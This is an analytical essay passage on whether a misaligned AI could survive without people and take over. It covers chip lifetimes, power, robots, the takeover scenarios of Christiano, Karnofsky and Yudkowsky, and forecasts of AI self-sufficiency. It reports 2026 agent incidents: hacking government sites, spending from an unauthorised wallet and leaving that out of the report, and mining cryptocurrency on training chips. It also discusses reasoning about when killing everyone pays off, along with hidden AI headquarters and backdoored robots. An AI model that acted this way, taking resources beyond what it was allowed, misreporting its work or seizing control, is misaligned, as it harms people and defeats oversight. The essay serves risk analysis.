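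People already pool scattered chips in a similar way. Fortune (2025) describes "distributed AI", which links unused chips in homes, offices, universities and crypto-mining servers, and reports that even the graphics processors in games consoles could work. These networks can be slower than a single data centre but are less disrupted when some machines fail. They also need the internet, which would fail soon after the electricity supply did, so Byrnes's robots would probably have to physically collect the chips.

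The AI would eventually need new chips. Byrnes grants that it would be a long while before the AI could run a semiconductor supply chain, but he thinks it could build a much simpler one than ours, because our industry has pursued low cost rather than simplicity. It could draw circuits with electron beams instead of ASML's lithography machines. Byrnes says an electron-beam machine can draw finer detail and is vastly easier to build, but is so slow that the human economy would never pay for the number required. An AI in no hurry could fill square kilometres of warehouses with millions of them. More speculatively, he suggests growing brain-like computers in vats, since brains show that ordinary materials are enough.

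The electron-beam idea would replace only the lithography machine. The AI would still need very pure silicon and chemicals, equipment to etch the wafers and add layers to them, and a supply of parts for its millions of slow machines. Byrnes's idea would make one of the hardest steps much easier, but he hasn't shown how a few robots would manage the others.

### How long would the electricity last?

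Byrnes told this story to a critic who had said that robots and solar-powered chips depend on human industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Byrnes asked what would break. The critic answered that the power generators would fail, the grid would collapse within days, and the AI would have no electricity for its chips after two weeks at most. He cited two Reddit comments, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes replied that he had put solar panels in the story so that the AI would not need a grid. The critic said he had missed that, and conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild the supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

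The power grid would probably fail if people stopped working. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. With nobody to make up for a failed plant or repair a fallen line, faults would accumulate until automatic switches began disconnecting whole regions to protect the equipment. Coal plants would also run out of fuel once they had burned the coal in their yards. Most data centres have diesel generators, but usually with fuel for only a day or two. Restarting a grid after it fails takes crews at many sites, working in a careful order.

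So most of the world's AI chips would probably lose power within weeks, even though they could work for years more. An AI could use them later, but only as fast as its robots could connect them to another power source.

Solar panels are the obvious source of power, although many household systems shut down when the grid does. Byrnes thinks a resourceful electrical engineer could get round this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels. But it would take more equipment than his story suggests. A data-centre chip such as Nvidia's H100 can draw about 700 watts, while a typical household panel produces around 400 watts in full sun and averages less than 100 over a day and night. Running one chip around the clock would take roughly ten panels and a bank of batteries. Car batteries wear out in a few years, though the AI could make them last longer by running only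 when the sun shone.

One human-level AI might also need many chips. The critic expected the first AI capable of transforming the world to use more computing power than Byrnes assumed, while Byrnes expects future systems to be far more efficient than present ones. If one copy needed 1,000 chips, the robots would have to wire up about 10,000 solar panels to run it around the clock, and something would have to control the robots while they did it. An AI that expected to lose the grid could set up a solar-powered site in advance.

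### How fast do the chips wear out?

If a fraction f of the working chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t.

If 2 per cent of the chips fail each year, half are gone after about 34 years, compared with 6.6 years at 10 per cent. Heninger's figure of five to seven years for a chip's lifetime corresponds to a failure rate of roughly 10 per cent, if he means the time by which half the chips have failed. Byrnes says that GPUs reportedly last for decades, which would require a rate closer to 2 per cent.

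Published failure rates for AI chips depend on what one counts as a failure. The rates are lowest when only replaced chips count. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the operators of Delta, a system at the University of Illinois, replaced four of 448 A100 chips in 895 days and two of 608 newer H100s in 146 days, or about 0.4 and 0.8 per cent a year. The A100s recorded 14,821 critical errors over the same 895 days, so almost every error ended without a replacement, often after a reset or a reboot. Six replacements are a very small sample, and Delta's chips were busy only about half the time.

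Counting interruptions as chip losses gives much higher rates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained a language model on about 16,000 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, of which 58.7 per cent involved GPUs. If each interruption involving GPUs had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 10 per cent of its chips a year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) estimates one failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, which by the same reasoning would mean losing 29 per cent a year.

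But most of these failures do not destroy a chip. Meta's list of what interrupted a job on about 32,000 GPUs includes software bugs, network cables and maintenance. One faulty machine can also cause repeated interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions, all involving corrupted numbers, to seven servers. Interruptions also matter more in training than they would to a scavenging AI. The chips in a training run ordinarily work in step, so a single fault stops them all, whereas an AI running as thousands of separate copies would lose one copy.

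An unattended data centre would lose chips faster than Delta's replacement rate suggests, because some repairs need a person on site. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta research clusters where software checks every server every five minutes and takes any that fails out of use until it passes all the checks again. If a server fails because of a loose connection and nobody is there to push it back in, its eight healthy GPUs stay out of use permanently.

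Chips also age, which a constant f ignores. The best records come from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues) reports about one failure a week in the early years, or 0.3 per cent of the GPUs per year. Failures began to multiply in the second half of 2015, and at the worst point Titan was losing 12 GPUs a day, an annual rate of 23 per cent. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) counts 4,220 failures among 19,319 of the older GPUs, peaking at an age of around three and a half years. If a stock of GPUs lost 0.3 per cent a year for two and a half years and 23 per cent a year after that, half would be gone in just over five years,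 which is within Heninger's range.

The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card that holds the chip, not in the chip itself. The engineers could not easily repair the cards and had to replace them. Because Nvidia had stopped making the part, they could replace only some of the GPUs at first, but by July 2017 they had obtained enough to replace 9,500. An AI without people would have no manufacturer to supply replacement parts.

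*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) found that a GPU's survival on Titan depended strongly on how well the machine cooled it. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, notes that more than 95 per cent of the GPUs nearest the cold air lasted three years. After six years, over 90 per cent were still working in the best positions and over 60 per cent in the worst. This supports Byrnes, who expects an AI with no hope of replacements to keep its chips free of dust and much cooler than their specifications require.

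| Evidence | Chips lost per year | Left after 10 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements of Delta's A100s, from Cui and colleagues | 0.4% | 96% | 173 years |
| Titan, best positions near the cold air, from Goedecke | 1.7% | 84% | 40 years |
| Titan, worst positions near the cold air, from Goedecke | 8% | 43% | 8.3 years |
| Meta's training run, if every GPU interruption killed a chip, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 10% | 35% | 6.6 years |
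| Titan at its worst, from Zimmer and colleagues | 23% | 7% | 2.7 years |

The 173-year figure is only a calculation, since nobody has run a GPU for nearly that long. But lifetimes well beyond Heninger's seven years look achievable. Goedecke mentions Google's claim that it has eight-year-old AI chips working at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke traces the popular claim that GPUs last "three years at most" to one anonymous interview.

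Companies often discard chips that still work, for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more by using that power for newer chips, which do more computing per watt. An AI that could not get new chips would not have this reason to discard old ones.

### Could it make new chips before the old ones ran out?

Suppose the AI could keep running until only a hundredth of its original chips still worked. It would have about 228 years to start making new ones if 2 per cent of the remaining chips failed each year, and about 44 years if 10 per cent did. Lee guessed that restarting the fabs without their experts would take decades in a world that still had billions of other workers and a functioning grid. Before conceding the point about solar power, Byrnes's critic suggested at least 300 to 3,000 years for AIs that had not automated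 the economy first, because they would have very little computing power and fewer easily accessible resources. After 300 years at 2 per cent, about one chip in 430 would be left. These guesses about rebuilding time vary far more than the estimates of chip life, so better failure statistics would not settle the disagreement.

The AI could make its supply of chips last longer by running a few at a time and storing the rest somewhere cool and dry. It could also manufacture older, larger designs, which are easier to make than today's most advanced chips. These would be enough if the AI could run on them, even slowly.

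However, the AI would have to get through the first month, and two robots would probably be too few for that. The unreliable robot from the previous section works for 40 hours before something breaks, then needs 10 hours of repairs. If one such robot is repairing another, it has about a one in five chance of breaking down before it finishes, which would leave nothing to fix either of them. The pair would probably last less than a week. With 100 robots, the chance of all of them being broken at once is negligible. Byrnes says that an AI would realistically have many solar-powered chips and robots spread around the world, and his argument depends more on this than on the robots being dexterous. They could be clumsy at first, as long as they could repair each other with the parts they found.

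How much equipment an AI could scavenge would depend on how the people had died. A pandemic would leave the chips and solar panels intact. A nuclear war would destroy many of them, along with roads and warehouses the AI could have used.

### Would an AI take the gamble?

Byrnes's scenario shows at most that an AI could survive without people. Heninger's argument is about whether it would risk killing everyone, which depends on its alternatives. Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of rebuilding after killing everyone, and q its estimate of its chance of reaching the same position by keeping people alive until machines can replace them. If it cares only about the distant future, it has reason to kill everyone early only if p is greater than q.

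An AI that already controlled the world would usually have a high q. It could keep people working while it practised making chips and fixed whatever went wrong. As Existential Risk Observatory points out, it would have billions of years ahead of it, so it would lose little by waiting a few decades. Killing everyone early would be a bad bet for an AI with a q of 0.99, even if its p were 0.9.

The situation would be different for an AI that expected its developers to shut it down next month or a rival AI to overtake it. If it put q at 0.1, it might accept a p of 0.3. Heninger's argument is therefore more reassuring about an AI that doesn't expect such a threat.

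An AI that had never made a chip would also have little evidence for estimating p. It might underestimate its chances and hold back, or overestimate them, kill everyone, and then gradually stop running over the following decades as its machines failed and it could not replace them.

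## Could an AI take what it needs without robots of its own?

Byrnes's imaginary AI starts with two robots. An AI without any could still take whatever software can reach over a network. People might also have already put it in charge of machines, or it might invent something that made ordinary robots unnecessary.

### Data, money and computing time

Digital resources are the easiest to seize, because software can take them by exchanging messages with another computer. AI agents have already taken some without permission, though only in small amounts.

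On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. This was apparently the first time an AI agent had hacked into a government system on its own, according to *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026).

The agent obtained less than that suggests. The site already gave anyone anonymous access to health statistics. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, add that it did not reach individuals' medical records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese,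 said that the agent had also written files to an internal server. OpenAI's account did not confirm this, and investigators were still looking into it in late September. If the agent did write files, that matters more than its access to file names, because an agent that can write files to a server is closer to being able to use the server.

Eight days after the Medicare breach, another OpenAI model spent money without permission. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to complete a task. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission but decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned." The wallet held only test cryptocurrency, according to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The model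 left the spending out of its report.

Computing time is the resource an AI could use most directly. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent, ROME, that took graphics processors meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to. Mining means doing calculations for a currency's network in return for new coins, so ROME was turning computing time into money.

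Most of these agents were just trying to finish a task. So were the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data, in July. They were taking a test of hacking ability, and Hugging Face had the answers. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI had removed or reduced the models' safety limits for the test. So these incidents are better evidence of what AI agents can take than of what they would want to take.

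Such thefts can also go unnoticed for months. OpenAI had published 19 incidents by mid-October. Forlini reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. An AI might likewise keep using stolen servers for months before anyone noticed. But OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which removes the access that many of these thefts depended on.

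An AI could keep some resources longer than others. Nobody can take back data that the AI has copied to a safe place. Stolen computing time lasts only until the owner notices and shuts the AI out. Money can last longer, but it is useful only if somebody is willing to sell what the AI wants. To replace a failed transformer, the AI would still need an electrician or a machine that can do the electrician's job.

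An AI that steals computing time also has its chips maintained by the owner's staff, as long as the owner doesn't notice the theft. Suppose an AI hid on 1 per cent of the chips in Microsoft's Wisconsin data centre. The nearly 550 people who work there would keep those chips running with the rest, without knowing that the AI existed. This would not reduce H\*, the minimum human workforce, because the AI would depend on the same staff as the data centre's other users, and on the same power stations and chip factories.

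### Machines that people have already handed over

An AI does not need to capture machines it already runs. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bases his main scenario on this in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023). He imagines a world that depends on AIs long before anything goes wrong. They design and run warehouses, factories and data centres, operate robots, write most of the world's code, and make most of its trades. They would also do the fighting if there were a war. Christiano considers this the most likely setting for an AI catastrophe.

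In such a world, people would understand less and less of what was going on. They would increasingly judge an AI by its results, because they could not follow its decisions, and they would rely on other AIs to catch the ones that misbehaved. Christiano does not think this has to end badly. Even in his optimistic futures, AIs eventually could take over if they all acted together, but things go well because they don't want to take over.

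Christiano worries that training could lead AI systems to take power from people. A system rewarded for results that look good might learn to flatter the people judging it, write code that fools their tests, or falsify the logs they would check. In the most extreme case, it would disempower people so that nobody could ever correct its score. He says it is unclear whether punishing the small offences developers discover would teach the system to behave well or to misbehave only when nobody can stop it.

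One of OpenAI's incidents resembles the early stages of this. A model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Forlini reports that the AI grading the model's work did not consistently flag this, and marked some of its answers correct. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's agents probably earned rewards for successful cheating, which would make them more likely to cheat again.

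In Christiano's scenario, the other AIs would stop or report a single AI that rebelled. He compares rebelling to joining a coup, which is worthwhile only if enough others join. Suppose a takeover needs the AIs that run 60 per cent of the world's machinery. An AI that expects only 10 per cent to join does better to keep obeying, but one that expects 80 per cent has a reason to join. The same AIs could behave perfectly for years and then all revolt within days, for example because a war had made human control look weak. The fewer AIs a takeover needs, the more easily a few defectors can set off the rest.

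The AIs would hardly have to seize anything in this scenario, since people would have already given them the machines for profit. They would only have to stop obeying and prevent people from taking the machines back. If AIs also ran the army, people might not be able to rely on it to retake the machines.

But an AI that runs a factory may not do all the work in it, and the factory still stops if its last ten workers stay at home. Christiano's scenario could therefore produce a takeover while H\* was still in the millions. The AIs could not survive without people unless they also ran machines that could do the remaining jobs.

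This is still some way off in late 2026. The driverless ore trucks in Western Australia and the robots in Aeon's warehouse mostly run on software built for one purpose, so a misaligned AI would first have to break into their control systems. Even then, the machines could do only what their designers intended. Seizing the ore trucks would bring the AI closer to running a mine without people, but it wouldn't help the AI run a data centre, because the trucks can't do jobs such as replacing a server's power supply.

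Christiano said in 2023 that people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, turned against them at once. A member of his audience objected that losing the power grid would kill a large fraction of humanity. He answered that he meant a revolt by only the most sophisticated AIs, not the failure of every electronic device, and that such a revolt would become more dangerous as these AIs took over more of the world's work. He called his conclusions speculative and put the chance of such outcomes at tens of per cent.

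### Starting with only an internet connection

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could defeat humanity even if they were no smarter than people and had no bodies. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

His argument depends on how many of them there could be. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computers that did the training could then provide

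10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If these copies did well-paid work, they could rent more computers and run more copies.

People could respond by switching off the servers. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would look for a place where they could operate safely, which he calls an "AI headquarters." They might use a company's servers for their own plans while deceiving the company into thinking that its AIs were working for it. They might recruit human allies, through promises, lies or threats, to rent servers and buy property. Because these would officially belong to people, the authorities would struggle to see what was going on. AIs that already operated military drones could defend some territory, or offer a government their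 help in exchange for protection.

From its headquarters, the group could earn money, hide copies of itself elsewhere, and gather enough weapons and allies to deter an attack, as many small countries do. Karnofsky also suggests that it could work with people to manufacture robots with hidden backdoors that the AIs could later use to take control.

Restricting AI to a few computers might not prevent this. Karnofsky cites the researcher Carl Shulman's description of a world with many computers and few AIs as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." One AI that hacked into enough servers to copy itself a few times could start making money and use it to rent more servers. To outsiders, this might look like traders running a lot of software.

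Software could do several of these steps without anyone's help, such as breaking into servers, trading, and renting computers online while posing as a customer. But people would have to do the physical steps of buying the building, connecting the power and making the first robots. Karnofsky's answer to how AIs could be dangerous without bodies begins with recruiting human allies. He also mentions operating robots remotely, which would require robots that already exist. The highest count for the first half of 2026 is roughly 40,000 humanoids, so if 300 million AI copies controlled all of them, there would be 7,500 copies for each robot.

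Karnofsky compares the AIs to a huge group of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. The comparison makes a good case that the AIs would be dangerous. But unlike those people, AIs on our servers would need our power stations to keep running, so Heninger's warning about suicide applies to them. Karnofsky's argument therefore gives much better support for a takeover in which people keep working than for one in which everybody dies.

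### Machines that copy themselves

An AI could get around the shortage of robots if it invented very small machines that copied themselves. Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this idea in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. In it, a superintelligent AI designs biological molecules, orders them from a company, and gets a person who doesn't know he is dealing with an AI to mix them. The molecules form a tiny factory, which builds better machines that multiply using sunlight and elements from the air.

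If this worked, one gram of machines that doubled every day would become more than a million tonnes in 40 days, provided they did not run short of energy or materials. The number of human workers the AI needed could fall from tens of millions to zero in a few weeks, without a growing robot industry that people might notice and attack.

Living things show that self-copying is possible. Algae multiply using little more than sunlight, water, air and a few minerals. But to keep an AI running, its machines would also have to generate electricity, and either repair chips or build some other kind of computer that the AI could run on. A brain is a computer that grows itself, but nothing in nature does all of this in a form that an AI could simply copy.

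Machines like these could also use living things as raw material. *But why would the AI kill us?* quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." The post gives a figure from memory that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight over the same area. If that is right, an AI would make a one-time gain equal to roughly ten days of sunlight. A commenter guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's total resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. The commenter thinks an AI is more likely to kill people because it is fighting other AIs and can't risk falling behind. The post replies that an AI that didn't care about people at all would take even a small gain.

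In their conversation, Cotra and Lee disagree about how likely the self-copying path is. Cotra describes superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce small, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She finds it hard to argue that the probability of this is very low. Lee expects that enough clever AIs would work something out, but he thinks they might need a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop. Their disagreement stems from different views of how quickly systems far more intelligent than the best scientists could discover radically new technology.

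Lee also compares robots to aeroplanes. We can build planes that are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but we are nowhere near building a bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and can land on a branch. He means that robots may never match the human body, which can heal a cut finger. His example partly supports Cotra, because machines made with biology's methods might repair themselves and avoid the breakdowns that make present robots expensive to maintain. But the example also shows how hard such machines would be to make, since engineers cannot yet build a bird that matches a real one.

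### Who does the first experiment?

Both versions of the self-copying path need people to do physical work at the start. In Yudkowsky's story, someone mixes the molecules, and in Cotra's, people and robots work in the laboratory. An automated laboratory, in which robots move most of the liquids, would need less human work, but people would still have to deliver the supplies, load them and fix the robots.

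The human labour involved is tiny compared with what a power grid needs, though. It might take a few people a few months, and an AI could perhaps hire them as any other customer would. So if the path worked, it would require human action, but only from very few people. A general refusal to work for AIs would offer little protection if even one laboratory didn't join in.

The more often an AI's designs work, the fewer experiments it would need. An AI can work entirely on a computer to design proteins, the large molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. But a laboratory still has to make each protein and test whether it works, for example whether it sticks to a chosen target.

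Suppose an AI wants a device with ten new proteins as its parts, and each design has a 10 per cent chance of working. If it designs each part once and tests nothing, the chance that all ten work is

0.1^10 = 10^-10,

or one in ten billion. If a laboratory can test each part separately, the AI needs about ten attempts per part, or roughly 100 in total. (This assumes that one part's success tells us nothing about another's, and that parts which work alone also work together.) On these assumptions, a laboratory that makes and tests 100 proteins turns a hopeless project into a manageable one.

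A much better designer would need fewer tests. If each part it designed had a 99 per cent chance of working, a device with ten parts would work first time in about 90 per cent of cases, and one with 100 parts in about 37 per cent. Yudkowsky's story depends on an AI with roughly this ability, because the person with the beaker gets few chances to start again. Nobody knows whether such an AI is possible. Copying itself is also a much harder task for a set of proteins than binding to a target.

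Experiments also take time that an AI can't always shorten by thinking faster. If a round of making and testing takes a week, and each round depends on the results of the last, 100 rounds take about two years and 1,000 take 19. Lee's "decades" would be about right if the project needed a thousand or more rounds. An AI that ran many experiments at once, or predicted most of the results correctly, might need only a few dozen rounds and finish within a year. Nobody knows how many rounds it would take to develop a self-copying machine, which is a good reason to agree with Cotra that it is hard to justify a very low probability.

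For now, an AI without robots of its own could seize only things that it can copy or log in to, including some machines that people have connected to a network. Stealing every password in the world would give it a great deal of power over people, but it would still need them to replace failed chips, change the filters in cooling systems, build power lines and run experiments.

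## How soon could machines replace the human work?

An AI that needs people to change filters and build power lines will need them until machines can do every job it depends on. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes this point as a milestone to forecast. She calls AIs self-sufficient if they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human had died.

The word "indefinitely" makes this demanding. The AIs could first make their code more efficient to fit more copies on the same hardware, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine quartz, make chips, and build data centres and power plants. Cotra adds that they would have to find new materials as old ones ran short, cope with pollution from their own factories, and protect themselves from rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms. In the earlier notation, Y(0), the upkeep that machines can manage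 with nobody working, would have to exceed the yearly wear, W, by enough to allow growth.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, adequacy is the first of three thresholds on the way to full automation. Suppose people and AIs together produce 100 units of chips and power a year. The AIs reach adequacy when they could produce even one unit without people. They reach parity when losing the AIs would reduce output by more than losing the people would. If the AIs alone could produce 15 units and the people alone 10, the AIs have passed parity, although losing either would be a disaster. They reach supremacy when output would rise if people stopped taking part, say to 101 units. Computers passed this point in chess some time ago, and a human partner now makes a chess program play worse.

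Self-sufficiency lies somewhere between adequacy and supremacy, and may not be at the same point as parity. If wear used up 30 units a year, AIs that could make 15 alone would be past parity but still losing their hardware. If they could make 31 alone, they could survive and grow a little, even though human help still more than tripled their output.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, and expects research to reach them first. When she wrote, she thought AI agents doing research alone would probably get stuck within weeks. But she expected them to reach adequacy in the next couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year.

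### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. In their conversation in June, Lee put the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra's forecast allows about five years for AI research and about five more for the physical work. She thinks this is enough because AIs that had taken over their own research could probably learn new skills, including operating robots, mining and making chips, from far less data than present systems need. The remaining work would mainly be installing the AIs in enough places and building enough machines for them to control. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry,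 which is lightly regulated and already automating its own research. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could take over that part of the work itself. She also sees some chance that AIs will skip ordinary robots and invent the small self-copying machines described in the previous section.

Lee's doubts are mostly about building the robots. According to Cotra, he had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AIs had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. But he has found in his reporting on robots that physical products take longer than people expect, because someone has to raise the money, build the factories and satisfy the regulators. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a robot that can replace a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones, and he doesn't think anyone is close to building that prototype.

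Growing from a first batch of 1,000 robots to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years implies that the number of robots doubles every 7 to 14 months, which is surprisingly fast. His median is 50 years, so most of the other 30 to 40 must be the wait for a robot worth mass-producing. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree mainly about when the doubling can start. Cotra asked whether they should extrapolate the trend once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it begins, but said nobody can predict how long it will take to make the robots easy to repair.

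Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch. Cotra wants a graph of how robot hands are improving, and wants to know whether anybody could build a great hand for $100 million. If they could, the problem would be price, which usually falls as manufacturers gain experience. She would lengthen her forecast for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated completely. Lee would shorten his if humanoid robots became more numerous, cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects.

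Production figures alone are weak evidence at present of how soon robots could replace human workers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that production of humanoid robots doubled every six months between 2022 and 2025. They call this trend "probably anomalous" because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. They put more trust in the ten-month doubling time for four-legged robots, which paying customers use to inspect and guard sites.

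All these forecasts put physical work later than mental work, but nobody knows how much later. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which AI automates a mental task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92. The gap comes from assuming that the physical task needs ten million times as much computing and that the world's computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. If computing power doubled every year instead, AI would automate the same tasks after about 3 and 27 years. The example helps show what the gap depends on, but its dates are of little use as forecasts.

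### Ten times the output with human hands

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how physical production might speed up in three stages once AI can do most mental work. First, AIs direct human workers. Next, robots replace the workers and build more robot factories. Finally, very small machines (nanotechnology) do the building.

During the first stage, an AI might direct each worker much as in Cotra's example of labourers with cameras and earpieces. It could also reorganise whole factories and coordinate many people on one project. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three numbers. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good advice to everyone might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better organisation might triple it. Finally, AI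 would put many office workers out of their jobs, and if they moved into manual work the manual workforce might double. Together that makes

2 × 3 × 2 = 12,

which they round to about ten.

The threefold gain from better organisation looks too high. A firm may be in the top group partly because it has the best workers, whose advantage is already included in the first number, or because it owns better machines, which advice can't supply. The gap is much smaller when economists measure output per unit of all inputs, including machines. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reports that an American plant that outperforms 90 per cent of its industry produces about 50 per cent more than the average from the same inputs. Using 1.5 instead of 3 lowers the total to six. Binder also thinks AI could remove only about a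 third of the differences between plants, because the rest reflect things like location, pricing and errors in the data.

People still do all the manual labour in this stage, but an AI would need fewer of them to maintain a given amount of hardware. If better advice and better organisation made each worker three times as productive (2 × 1.5), a minimum human workforce of 20 million would fall to about 6.7 million. The extra doubling from office workers wouldn't reduce this minimum, since it comes from employing more people.

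### How long would robot factories take to copy themselves?

The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that robots that could build more robots without people might at first double in about a year.

One way to estimate the speed of replacement is to calculate how quickly existing factories could pay for an equal number of new ones. In 2022 American manufacturers added value worth a little under half of their buildings and equipment. If all of it had gone into new factories, they would have needed about two years to double their buildings and equipment. Automated factories could run day and night, and Davidson and Hadshar think very capable AI managers could cut the time by a factor of two to four. But complex factories often take more than a year to build. Davidson and Hadshar's overall estimate is that doubling would take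 roughly a year or less.

The other way is to ask how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock might do three times as much, and twice as much again if an AI directed it as well as the best workers, so its work would be worth

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000

a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that the maker can spread the cost of its factory over many years. A robot population that doubled every five months would need new factories just as often, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it again to about a year, because AI would replace the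 engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's present cost.

They call the work a rough research note, and their estimate of the time each early doubling would take varies from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. That difference matters a good deal over ten doublings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a simpler example and gets a figure in between. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them work on making more factories, their number doubles about every 2.5 years.

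Davidson and Hadshar expect the doublings to speed up, because manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. They think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. They base the top speed of the nanotechnology stage on how fast animals with brains can multiply. A fruit fly population can double in days, and a rat population in about six weeks.

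### What Binder calculated from government tables

A rough ratio for all of manufacturing can hide a shortage in one industry that all the others need. To catch such shortages, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, tracks 402 American industries separately. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

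The tables show, for example, how much ore, coal and electricity go into each dollar's worth of steel. Companion tables show how much machinery steelmakers own, and other government data show how fast it wears out. Binder removes the workers from every industry and adds the robots and computers that would replace them. Other industries in the tables then have to make those machines. He assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces, and looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this mix.

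A single workshop shows the principle. If it owns $100 of equipment and can turn out $70 of new equipment a year, after paying for materials and wear, it grows at a rate of 0.7. Its doubling time is

0.693 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1 year,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Binder's answer for the whole economy is also about a year. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses a slightly shorter list of 398 industries, shows how the result changes as he makes the calculation more realistic. These figures are for factories that run day and night, with pauses for maintenance.

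| What Binder includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy also become more expensive | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| Building and delivery also take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The present economy grows much more slowly than Binder's automated economy would, because Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would also be pointless without more people to staff them. The automated economy would make very different things, with machinery accounting for about 17 per cent of output, compared with about 1 per cent in America now.

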